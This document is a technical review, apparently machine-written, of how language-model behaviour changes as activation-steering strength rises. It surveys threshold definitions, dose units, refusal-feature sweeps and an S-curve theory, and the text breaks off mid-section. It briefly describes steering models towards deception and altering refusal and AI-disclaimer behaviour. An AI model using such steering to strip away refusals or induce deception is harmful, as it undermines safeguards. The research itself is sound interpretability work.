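# Threshold and dose-response effects in activation steering of language models

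## Steering, dose and four meanings of "threshold"

Activation steering is a method for changing what a language model writes without retraining it. The model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. Steering adds a fixed vector to these numbers while the model runs. The vector corresponds to a concept or a behaviour, such as a famous building or the habit of refusing requests, and a multiplier sets how much of it the researcher adds. Much of the research on steering concerns how to find good vectors, and the effect of the multiplier has had less attention. The main question is whether behaviour changes gradually as the multiplier grows, or hardly changes up to some level and then changes in many respects at once.

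In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a May 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic steered its model Claude to keep referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. Louapre used an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and replaced the bridge with the Eiffel Tower. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split activations into many separate features, one of which responded to mentions of the tower. Louapre scaled the vector to length 1 and added it at layer 15 of the model's 32 layers, at strengths from 0 to about 14. Another language model then graded the answers to 50 prompts from 0 to 2 for mention of the tower, for following the instruction and for fluency.

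Below a strength of 5, the answers were almost the same as without steering. Between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the Eiffel Tower, while fluency and instruction following fell rather abruptly. Louapre put the threshold at 7 to 9. At higher strengths, the mentions became rarer and the text broke down into strings such as "E E E E E". Even at 8.5, the best compromise, the average grade was only about 0.75 out of 2 for the concept and about 1 for fluency.

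The critical strength also varied with the prompt. At strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but its answer to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect. At strength 11, the first answer was repetitive gibberish, and the second clearly mentioned the tower.

### Where the vector goes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). This vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network adds an output computed from the token's own vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and most researchers add the steering vector there. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a vector added at layer 15 stays in the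 sum up to the last layer, unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

The model normalises its copy of the stream before attention and before the feed-forward network. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma families use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a fixed, learned factor. The vectors h and 3h therefore give the same result. Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that this emphasises the activation's direction rather than its length.

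After the last layer the model normalises once more and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits y into probabilities, from which the model draws the next token:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

If only two tokens are possible, the difference between their logits equals the log-odds of the first, log(p/(1−p)), where p is its probability. Equal changes in log-odds produce very unequal changes in probability. A rise from −6 to −4 takes the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, which a reader would probably never notice, whereas a rise from −1 to 1 takes it from 27% to 73%.

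### Building a vector and adding it

The commonest recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, instructed a model to write 500 texts that exhibit a concept, such as joy or evil. For the negative set they took 500 texts with the opposite concept, or 500 that the model to be steered had written from an empty prompt. They ran both sets through that model, recorded the residual stream at one layer, and averaged it over the tokens of each text and then over the texts. With μ₊ and μ₋ for the two averages, the steering vector is

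v = μ₊ − μ₋

and steering replaces each activation h by

h ← h + αv.

The multiplier α is the steering strength, or dose. A negative α moves the activation away from the concept. Contrastive activation addition, a closely related method, uses matched pairs. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) made each pair from one prompt with two opposed answers, subtracted the activations at one answer from those at the other, and averaged the differences over all the pairs.

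The formula doesn't specify which tokens receive the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues added it at every position of the prompt, while *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, added it only at the last position. Using the same α at more positions makes the overall intervention larger, so a reported dose should include the positions as well as the layer.

### Three ways to state a dose

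Researchers usually report α itself, which is enough within one experiment where the vector and layer are fixed. But α values can't be compared directly across models, because neither v nor h has a standard length. The length of h grows with depth, roughly in proportion to the layer number in Louapre's measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. It also differs between model families and even between numerical formats. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, compressing a Qwen model to four-bit numbers raised the typical length at layer 10 to about 430, compared with about 50 in models with 16-bit numbers. As a result, α = 60 in Qwen and α = 2 in Llama were the same fraction of the activation, and they had the same qualitative effects. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports coefficients of 8 to 14 for Llama and 200 to 1,200 for Gemma, and attributes the difference mainly to different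 conventions for scaling the feature vectors.

Raw units can also contribute to a false finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with an uncorrected procedure, and the effect grew steadily with model size, as if larger models were easier to steer. However, the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clean relation to model size. When they set the dose as a fixed fraction of the activation's length and chose layer and strength on separate concepts, no significant trend remained. Raw units were only part of the problem, since correcting the outcome measure or the choice of layer and strength also removed the trend.

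Relative strength avoids the problem of scale. It is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation:

η = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

Raj divides by the average length of unsteered activations at the layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales the addition to each token's own activation, so every token receives the same fraction of its activation length. The two versions agree only where lengths vary little from token to token. On this scale, Louapre's threshold is about half the typical activation length, which was around 15 at that layer.

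The remaining unit is the angle through which steering turns the activation. Take an activation of length 100 and a steering vector of length 10 at right angles to it, with α = 5. The added vector has length 50, so the relative strength is 0.5. The new activation has length √(100² + 50²) ≈ 112 and has turned by arctan(0.5), about 27 degrees. Doubling α to 10 gives a relative strength of 1 and a turn of 45 degrees. Doubling it again gives 63 degrees, and no strength takes the turn beyond 90. The choice of unit can therefore affect the apparent shape of a curve. For a given activation, relative strength only rescales the horizontal axis, but the angle compresses its upper end.

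If h and v are not at right angles but at an angle φ, the turn θ follows from

tan θ = η sin φ / (1 + η cos φ).

At a relative strength of 0.5, an activation that already leans towards the concept (φ = 60°) turns by 19 degrees, and one that leans away from it (φ = 120°) turns by 30. The same α therefore rotates different tokens' activations by different angles, which is a main point of *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026). The paper also tests direction and length separately in seven models. Simple classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity worked about as well on activations scaled to unit length as on the originals, while classifiers given only the length were near chance.

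The activation's length still affects text quality. At a strong rotation, making the activation 20% longer improved perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, with little change in the intended effect. None of these units guarantees a fair comparison between models. Two models may differ in their sensitivity to the same displacement, and Wu and colleagues warn that equal relative strength need not mean an equal functional dose.

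### The vocabulary of dose and response

A dose-response curve plots a measured effect against steering strength. The terms for describing it come from pharmacology. The floor is the level of the effect without steering, and saturation is the levelling-off at the top. The half-maximal strength, α₅₀, is the strength at which the effect reaches half of its largest value. The slope tells how fast the effect grows with the dose. Pharmacologists often fit all this with the Hill equation, which for an effect that starts from zero reads

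E(α) = E_max · αⁿ / (α₅₀ⁿ + αⁿ).

With n = 1, the dose must increase 81-fold to raise the effect from 10% to 90% of its maximum. With n = 4, a threefold increase is enough, and the effect rises from 6% of its maximum at half of α₅₀ to 94% at twice α₅₀. Plotted on a coarse grid of doses, this curve looks much like a switch, although it is smooth everywhere.

Two dose-response curves can differ in position or in height. A vector that needs less strength for the same result is more potent, and one that reaches a higher maximum has more efficacy. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which compares the steering of models in chat and in agent settings, measures potency by the horizontal distance between curves, because a ratio of slopes changes with the dose and fails once a curve has reached its ceiling.

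Steering curves often rise and then fall, a shape the Hill equation cannot describe. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) swept coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the expression of a personality trait peaked at low to moderate values and then declined, while the coherence and relevance of the answers dropped throughout. On such a curve, the half-maximal strength has to refer to the rising side. The usable range is the range of strengths where the intended effect is present and the text is still coherent, and it may end before the effect peaks.

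The shape also depends on which probability is measured. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the probability of most single words related to the concept rises and then falls as α grows, but the probability of the concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. They also prove that in a transformer with normalisation, the logits approach a limit that depends only on the steering vector. A plateau at extreme strength may therefore mean only that the output no longer depends on the prompt.

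### What "threshold" can mean

Sometimes "threshold" means only that the curve is steep, so a small increase in dose produces a large increase in effect. Louapre's threshold is of this kind because it is based on how abruptly the average grades change. The Hill curve with n = 4 also has a threshold in this sense, although it doesn't involve a switch between states.

A different claim is that the curve is flat at low doses, meaning that steering has little or no effect over a range of strengths. Whether the curve looks flat depends heavily on the measure. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the probabilities of a concept's words can change while they are still too small for the words to appear noticeably in sampled text. A count of texts that mention the concept then stays near zero while the log-odds rise. A flat start may be followed by a jump or by a slow, straight rise.

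A stronger claim is that the internal state is all-or-none, meaning that the network is in one of two conditions, with no stable intermediate degrees. Bimodality would be evidence for this. At one fixed strength, the internal measurements from many trials would fall into two groups with few in between. An average curve cannot show whether the state is all-or-none, because the average over prompts rises smoothly if each prompt jumps at its own dose, and a steep average can come from trials that all shift gradually together.

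*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports bimodal scores, with steered answers either mostly on topic or completely derailed. These scores are for written answers, and a single early word can send an answer either way, so they can be bimodal without two separate states in the activations. The paper also defines a "threshold boost value" as the steering strength at which the average score is 30 out of 100. This is a calibration point and doesn't imply any particular shape for the dose-response curve.

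Finally, "threshold" can mean that steering begins to affect many tasks at the same dose. For example, a concept vector would start to change free writing, multiple-choice answers and the model's reports about its own state all at that dose. Showing this requires a separate dose-response curve for each task, using the same vector at the same layer.

Ignition is a term from neuroscience for the sudden, self-amplifying switch of a representation into a state that many other processes can use. Showing it requires finding a flat start, an all-or-none internal state and a common onset across tasks together. A steep average curve is not enough. Each of the three findings has a more ordinary explanation on its own. The start might be flat because later layers cancel small additions. Trials might split into two groups, as an all-or-none state predicts, because of a part of the network that serves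 only one task. A common onset might simply be the dose at which the text breaks down, since that harms every task. No one has yet shown all three findings in one steered model.

There are three competing explanations for the thresholds that researchers observe. The simplest is that activations change smoothly with the dose, but converting logits into probabilities and then into words makes the change look sudden. Another is that normal activations lie on plateaus where later layers correct small disturbances, so steering has little effect until it pushes the activation off the plateau. The most demanding explanation is ignition, in which a concept that passes a critical strength amplifies itself and becomes available to many tasks at once.

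## What happens to behaviour as steering strength rises

The studies agree that strong steering ruins the text. Before that point, the intended effect may rise and then fall, rise until the text breaks down, change in steps, or hardly change. Whether there is a threshold depends mainly on what happens at low doses, which few studies have measured closely.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

The sweep from 1 to 20 mentioned above covered the widest range of behaviours. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including stock characters such as pirates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, style cues such as capital letters, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They computed each vector as a difference of means from 200 examples. The full study used 1,000 evaluation prompts per behaviour.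 GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question, in separate calls.

As described above, trait expression rose and then fell as steering strength increased. Coherence and relevance came close to zero at large coefficients, so trait expression probably fell because the text no longer expressed much of anything. A minority of behaviours, mostly format and style, scored higher with stronger steering. One likely reason is that a judge can still recognise formatting such as double spacing in an incoherent answer.

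Stock characters and style cues had the highest peaks in this sweep, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier. But the order is different in the paper's average trait scores under steering, where personality traits scored 90.8 and stock characters 67.1. The rise and fall that the groups share is therefore better established than their order.

The coefficient at which the effect peaks depends on the vector as well as the behaviour. For a vegan persona, vectors made from few examples worked best at low coefficients. With more examples, the trait score kept growing as the coefficient rose, and the text collapsed at a higher coefficient.

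The lowest coefficient in this sweep was 1, which isn't a small dose because it already adds the whole difference of means. The sweep therefore can't show whether the curve starts flat.

### Concepts in free text

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, gives curves for far more concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma-2-9B at layers 20 and 31, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, they collected answers to 10 instructions at 14 strengths, each a multiple of the concept's highest activation on a set of test texts. A language model graded the answers on the three scales that Louapre later adopted.

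As steering strength rose, the instruction grade fell steadily for every steering method. The concept grade rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but rose more or less continuously in the later ones. The shape of the dose-response curve can therefore differ between layers of the same model.

AxBench is less informative about low doses. It plots the concept grade against the instruction grade, with the dose varying along each curve, which shows the trade-off but not the dose at which a concept first appears. Each curve also averages over hundreds of concepts, and the effects are weak. Even at the best strength for each concept, steering with a difference of means reached an overall grade of only 0.16 to 0.32 out of 2, compared with 0.70 to 1.08 for an instruction in the prompt.

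The Eiffel Tower sweep covers a single concept but shows the effects of low steering strengths much better. The grades hardly moved below a strength of 5. A three-level grade could hide small changes, but in Louapre's data two automatic measures of the same answers also stayed near their unsteered values below 5 and then rose. These were the average improbability of the text under the unsteered model and the share of repeated three-word sequences. Both depend on the words the model wrote, so they would also miss small changes in word probabilities.

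When Louapre repeated the test at the best strength, 8.5, with 400 prompts and answers up to twice as long, the concept grade rose from about 0.75 to 1.03 and fluency fell from about 1 to 0.78. Longer answers leave more room to mention the tower and to repeat text, so answer length may also shift the curve.

A strength of 8.5 is 1.8 times the feature's largest activation in ordinary text. Anthropic reported using 5 to 10 times the largest activation for its own features. In Llama, that would mean strengths of about 24 to 48, but Louapre found that almost anything above 20 gave gibberish. A multiple that works in one model can therefore be far too high for another.

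Other tasks show a similar rise and fall. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a roughly single-peaked curve for the number of answers that steering revised when prompts contradicted what the model had learned in training.

### Steps in a personality questionnaire

In free text, an effect can grow one mention at a time, but a multiple-choice answer has no intermediate degrees, and its curve looks different. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, studied the Big Five, the traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a questionnaire in the role of 406 fictional characters, then ran a linear regression from the model's activations to the characters' trait scores. They used the regression weights as steering vectors, which they added in every layer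 at the last token of the prompt. The text stayed coherent up to a steering strength of |α| = 0.4 and turned into gibberish beyond that.

In the main test, the model chose the five statements that fitted best from a set of five extraverted and five introverted ones. With the most reliable vector, its choices moved in steps, without reversals, from introverted to extraverted as α rose from negative to positive. Steps were unavoidable because five choices allow only six possible test scores, but the doses at which the choices changed were also unequally spaced. This can happen without any jump inside the network. If steering raises the scores of all extraverted statements at an even rate, each one still overtakes competing statements at its own dose, depending on how far behind it started.

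Frising and Balcells derived a second vector from activations during the model's answers, and its effects were more gradual but less reliable. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength. Open-ended answers barely changed either, although the researchers judged these by reading them, not scoring them. A steering strength that reverses a model's questionnaire answers may therefore leave its ordinary writing almost unchanged. The curves cover only extraversion and one questionnaire prompt, so they can't show how typical this is.

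### When one behaviour replaces another

A measured behaviour can decline at higher steering strengths because a different behaviour replaces it, as well as because the text breaks down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) describe such replacement in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Their main example is a feature in layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B that is most active when the model says it has no feelings or opinions because it is an AI. They scaled the feature's vector to length 1, tried five coefficients and collected 96 answers at each to questions such as whether the model is sentient.

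Without steering, 87.5% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Steering in either direction lowered the share, to 72.9% at −500 and 3.1% at −1,000, and to 34.4% at 500 and zero at 1,000. At 500, the model wrote instead in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. A standard check for loops and very short answers found neither at this strength, but the vocabulary was much narrower, and only 12 of the 96 answers were varied and free of repeated phrases.

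In Gemma-2-2B, a coefficient of −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share using a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, while the text stayed about as varied as normal. The two behaviours thus have different dose-response curves along the same vector, and a study that counted only disclaimers would have recorded a partial loss of effect.

A dose-response curve needs a measure of coherence beside it, as two further Qwen features show. For one, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary was zero at a strength of −1,000, 50% without steering and 98.6% at 500, then declined slightly at 1,000. For the other, the share appeared to peak and then fell to 1.4% at 1,000, but 88.9% of the answers at that strength were loops or word salad. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further coherent switch between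 behaviours, partly because the text had usually degenerated by the time its style changed.

This design is too coarse to reveal a flat start. Activations at that layer had an average length of 1,577 over the prompt and about 840 in the answers, so a single step of 500 is between 0.3 and 0.6 in relative strength. That is at least about as wide as the whole flat region in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

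### Refusal on finer grids

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) has the most closely spaced low strengths. Khan, Channawar and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on hundreds of sparse autoencoder features connected with refusing unsafe requests. They used 100 prompts, detected refusals by keywords, and recorded for each feature the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

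In Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, 88 of 100 features reached that mark. Of these, 23 reached it at a coefficient of 2, 39 at 3, 25 at 5 and one at 10. None reached it at 1 or below. In Llama 3.1 8B at layer 23, all 300 features reached the mark, most of them at 5.

This result is consistent with a flat start but doesn't establish one, because the test counts a rise of less than 10 points as no effect, and a smooth curve can also start with a rise that small. For example, if a model refuses 5% of the prompts without steering and 15% at α = 3, and its log-odds of refusing rise linearly with the dose, it would refuse 7.3% at α = 1. That rise of 2.3 points is also smaller than the 3 to 4 points by which the refusal rate varied with prompt wording in pilot runs.

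Khan and colleagues consider their onset values likely overestimates, because their keyword method found only 57.5% of actual refusals. Their coefficients are also hard to convert into strength relative to the model's activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of 772 at the same layer of the same model. With vectors of length 1, a coefficient of 3 would be only 0.4% of that length, which suggests that the two studies scaled their vectors differently.

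*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* reports complete curves for refusal, based on 200 prompts per model and fitted with a four-parameter logistic, an S-shaped curve with adjustable floor, ceiling, midpoint and slope. For steering that raises refusal in chat, the midpoint was at a strength of 4.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, 17.8 in Qwen2.5-3B, 33.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B. When the same tasks came with instructions for using tools as an agent, the midpoint rose to 5.9 in Llama and fell to 20.6 in Qwen2.5-7B.

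These fits needed carefully placed doses. In an older set of Llama 3.1 8B data, the measured rate was 72% at a dose of 4 and zero at 8, 12, 16 and 32. The transition took place between two neighbouring doses, so more measurements above 8 could not reveal its shape. To avoid this, the newer sweeps began with a small pilot to locate the transition, then measured at least five doses around it. That is enough to estimate the midpoint, but it leaves few points for testing whether the curve is flat at the bottom.

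Even in the newer data, the position of the transition is clearer than its shape. The logistic curve was the best of the candidate functions in only one of five series. A fit can also fail when the doses are high enough to make the text incoherent. In OLMo-2-7B, steering in the agent setting had almost its full effect at a dose of 30 and none at 43, where only 2 of 200 answers were still coherent. The fitted midpoint was 37, an untested dose on the falling side of the curve. S-shaped curves are nevertheless common, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues report them in eleven models.

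### Differences between model families

The blog post *Same recipe, different curves* reports a small experiment comparing three models under one procedure. Its author extracted directions for formality, sentiment and verbosity, expressed the dose as relative strength and ran three random seeds at each point. A word-based score measured formality. Repetition, together with perplexity under the unsteered model, showed where coherence failed.

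In Qwen2.5-7B, the formality effect peaked at a relative strength of about 0.04 to 0.055, then reversed at higher strengths as the text degenerated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect kept rising until the text became incoherent. The best usable strength for Llama was therefore the highest that still gave coherent text, 0.197, about 3.6 times the best strength for Qwen. General ability also fell more sharply in Qwen at high strengths.

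The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Two larger studies of Llama 3.1 8B, by Louapre and by Bas and Novak, did find a decline at high doses, in both cases as the text collapsed. "Rises and then falls" and "rises until coherence fails" may therefore describe the same curve, cut off at different doses. The blog post adds that Qwen's best dose lay inside the coherent range and Llama's at its edge. The experiment used only one vector for each concept-model pair, and its author presents the results as evidence that such differences exist, not as an estimate of their size.

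Some of the apparent difference between families comes from the units used to measure steering strength. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, the raw half-maximal strengths for refusal in chat spanned a factor of 479. Dividing them by each model's typical activation length brought five series from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models to within a factor of 2.7. Those series include the same two Llama and Qwen models as the blog post. The gap of 3.6 for formality is wider than that, so it may come as much from the formality vectors as from the architectures. Including Gemma-3-12B widened the corrected range for refusal to a factor of 22.

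Measuring steering strength relative to activation length doesn't give a common threshold even within one model family. Louapre's best strength for Llama was more than half the activation length, whereas in the blog experiment Llama's output became incoherent just above a fifth. The two experiments used different concepts and different methods of finding a vector.

The blog post also shows that a flat curve can come from a noisy steering vector rather than a model that is resistant to steering. In Mistral-7B, formality steering had almost no effect in either direction. The author extracted the vector again from different subsets of the data and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. The values were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so the vector was mostly noise. A sentiment vector for the same model, extracted from the same share of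 the data, was stable at 0.95 and did change the text. The formality vectors for Qwen and Llama passed a similar test, at 0.97 and 0.83.

A stable vector can still be a poor choice for steering. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), some sparse autoencoder features respond well to a concept in the input but have little influence on the output, and steering with them has no visible effect on the text. A lack of change at low steering strengths is therefore better evidence of a threshold if the same vector clearly works at higher strengths, as it did for the Eiffel Tower.

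### Which studies could have seen a flat start

To detect a flat start, a study must test several doses between zero and the first visible effect and report the outcome at each. Louapre did both and found a flat region for one feature in one model. Khan and colleagues tested suitable doses, but their criterion excludes small effects. Frising and Balcells's questionnaire could also show a flat stretch around zero, but because the model chooses among fixed statements, one would appear even if its preferences shifted smoothly.

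Other studies tested low steering strengths but published no dose-response curve from them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* lists twelve steering factors between 0.2 and 20, half of them no higher than 2, and uses them to select the best factor for each concept. This selection is sensible for comparing methods, but it discards the information about where the effect begins.

The same intervention can also look abrupt or gradual depending on which setting the researcher varies. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method that multiplies attention keys, the vectors that determine how much weight each earlier token receives, instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. As the multiplier rose, the change in the model's activations levelled off almost immediately, whereas steering more layers increased the change smoothly.

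The table shows the main curves by behaviour, model and measure. Strengths are in each study's own units, except in the blog experiment, which used relative strength.

| Study | Model and layer | Behaviour and measure | Strengths | Shape of the curve | Able to show a flat start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 50 behaviours; trait score from a judge | 1 to 20 | Rises, then falls; some style cues gain from stronger steering | No, begins too high |
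| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Coherence and relevance; scores from a judge | 1 to 20 | Fall throughout | No, begins too high |
| Wu, Arora and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and 9B, earlier layers | 500 concepts per layer; concept grade | 14 factors | Rises, then falls | Not from the published averages |
| Wu, Arora and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and 9B, later layers | 500 concepts per layer; concept grade | 14 factors | Rises more or less throughout | Not from the published averages |
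| Louapre | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 15 | Eiffel Tower; concept grade | 0 to about 14 | Flat up to 5, then rises and falls | Yes, and found one |
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B, every layer | Extraversion; choice of statements | Coherent up to ±0.4 | Unequally spaced steps | Only partly, since the choices move in steps |
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B, every layer | Personality in open-ended text; reading | Coherent up to ±0.4 | Barely changes | No, lacks a score |
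| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Qwen3-1.7B, layer 20 | AI disclaimers; share of answers | −1,000 to 1,000 in steps of 500 | Falls in both directions | No, steps too wide |
| Khan and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Refusal; keywords | 0 to 20, four values from 0 to 1 | No rise of 10 points below 2 | Yes, but blind to small effects |
| *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* | Six models | Refusal in coherent answers | Separate range for each model | Mostly S-shaped; collapses in one series | Only partly, with few doses below the transition |
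| *Same recipe, different curves* | Qwen2.5-7B | Formality; word-based score | Relative strength | Peaks at 0.04 to 0.055, then reverses | Not examined |
| *Same recipe, different curves* | Llama 3.1 8B | Formality; word-based score | Relative strength | Rises until coherence fails, just above 0.197 | Not examined |
| *Same recipe, different curves* | Mistral-7B | Formality; word-based score | Relative strength | Flat | No, unstable vector |

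## The first view: smooth change inside, a threshold only in the output

The simplest explanation of a threshold is that the network's internal state changes smoothly as steering gets stronger. Equal increases in steering strength change the log-odds of a behaviour by about the same amount. The threshold appears only when the softmax turns logits into probabilities and the model samples words from them. A behaviour that is very rare without steering can gain a lot of log-odds before anyone sees it in the text.

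Suppose a behaviour follows the rule

log-odds = −6 + 6α.

Its probability is then p = 1/(1 + e^(6 − 6α)). The table shows what a researcher can expect from collecting 40 answers at each strength.

| Steering strength α | Log-odds | Probability | Expected cases in 40 answers | Chance of no case in 40 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.25 | −4.5 | 1.1% | 0.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | −3 | 5% | 1.9 | 14% |
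| 0.75 | −1.5 | 18% | 7.3 | below 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 20 | practically zero |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 82% | 32.7 | practically zero |
| 1.5 | 3 | 95% | 38.1 | practically zero |

The log-odds rise by 1.5 from each row to the next, but the counts stay near zero up to α = 0.5 and then climb steeply. The slope of the probability is 6p(1 − p), which is 0.015 at α = 0 and 1.5 at α = 1. A small increase in dose therefore has about a hundred times as much effect at the midpoint as at the start. The rise from 10% to 90% takes a 2.2-fold increase in dose, from 0.63 to 1.37. On the Hill curve with n = 4, the same rise takes a threefold increase.

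A few dozen answers are too few to reveal the early part of the curve. At α = 0.25 the behaviour is more than four times as likely as without steering, yet most samples of 40 answers don't show it at all. A researcher would need about 270 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and the unsteered model would also show it at least once in about half of samples that size. Reading the probability directly from the logits avoids this problem.

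The flat start in this example comes from the initial log-odds of −6. If they started at 0, the probability would change fastest at α = 0, with no flat start. In general, if the log-odds are b + aα, the probability reaches 50% at α = −b/a, so a rarer behaviour needs a higher dose. This could explain why the Eiffel Tower took over Louapre's "Who are you?" answer at a lower strength than the answer about business ideas, if the unsteered model was somewhat more likely to mention the tower when asked who it was.

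Sampling settings can sharpen the curve further. Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so the probability in the example is 0.2% at α = 0.5 and 99.8% at α = 1.5. At temperature zero, the model always outputs the most likely token. With only two candidate tokens, the output flips at exactly α = 1, even though the log-odds change linearly with α.

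### A model simple enough to solve

An S-shaped response to steering has appeared in theory before. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) derives a lower bound on behaviour that follows the tanh function, an S-curve from −1 to 1, minus an error term that grows with steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the curve itself, but for a language and a network much simpler than English and a transformer.

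In their setting, a concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. Their example is a vocabulary of nine letters, with the concepts "lower case" (a, b, c), "upper case" (A, B, C) and "Greek" (α, β, γ). Each context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, though the next token may come from another. The next token has one of two probabilities, the higher if it belongs to the context's concept and the lower if it doesn't. For instance, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

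The network is an "unconstrained features model". It assigns each context its own vector h, which training can set freely, and multiplies h by a matrix W to get the logits. It has no attention, stacked layers or normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. When they trained such a model on one of these artificial datasets, its loss came within about 0.0001 of the theoretical minimum.

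Steering adds αv to h, where v is a difference of means. Because W is linear, this adds α times a fixed number to each token's logit. For token z the number is

M(z) = average of log p(z) after positive contexts − average of log p(z) after negative contexts,

where the positive contexts express the target concept and the negative ones do not. The probability of z under steering is then

p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′)),

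with the sum over the whole vocabulary. For any two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes by α times the difference between their M values. In this model, then, the straight line is exact. Tokens of the target concept have a positive M, and all others have an M of zero or less.

### Why single words peak but the concept keeps rising

The formula also explains why a word related to the concept can become less likely at high strengths. The derivative of p_α(z) with respect to α is p_α(z)·(M(z) − M̄), where M̄ is the average of M over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its M is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises the average until it exceeds the M of almost every token. A token's probability falls once the average exceeds its M.

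By the token theorem, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls as steering strength increases. Every token outside the target concept peaks at a lower strength than every token inside it. The tokens with the highest M become more likely throughout, because the average M never exceeds theirs, and those with the lowest M become less likely throughout. The strength at which a token peaks also depends on the prompt.

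For example, in a made-up vocabulary of three tokens, "the" has M = 0, "glad" has M = 2 and "ecstatic" has M = 3.

| α | "the" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words | Log-odds of the joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% | −3.9 |
| 1 | 85.0% | 11.5% | 3.5% | 15.0% | −1.7 |
| 2 | 35.4% | 35.5% | 29.1% | 64.6% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 29.7% | 66.3% | 96.0% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 14.1% | 85.6% | 99.7% | 6.0 |

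"Glad" peaks between α = 2 and α = 3, then declines as "ecstatic" increases, but their combined total keeps rising. Counting only "glad" would make strong steering appear to weaken joy.

The concept theorem describes the log-odds of the target concept's combined probability. They start at their unsteered value and rise at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it, with both averages again weighted by the current probabilities. This difference is always positive, so the concept's probability rises at every strength and follows an S-shaped curve. The rate isn't constant. In the example, it grows from 2.1 towards 3 as "ecstatic" replaces "glad", so the log-odds curve bends slightly upwards.

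Describing the curve as S-shaped is not very informative, because stretching the horizontal axis unevenly can turn any curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 into a standard S-curve. The proof is more informative because it limits the stretching. The slope of the log-odds can never exceed the gap between the largest and smallest M in the vocabulary, which rules out a sudden jump. But this limit follows from the assumptions, since a network with a single linear step cannot jump. The theorem therefore shows that a threshold-like curve doesn't require an internal switch, but not that real networks lack one.

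### The test on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested both theorems on a one-layer GPT they trained, three sizes of GPT-2, two Gemma 3 models, three Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered the models towards 12 concepts, including joy, depression, lying, mathematics and medicine.

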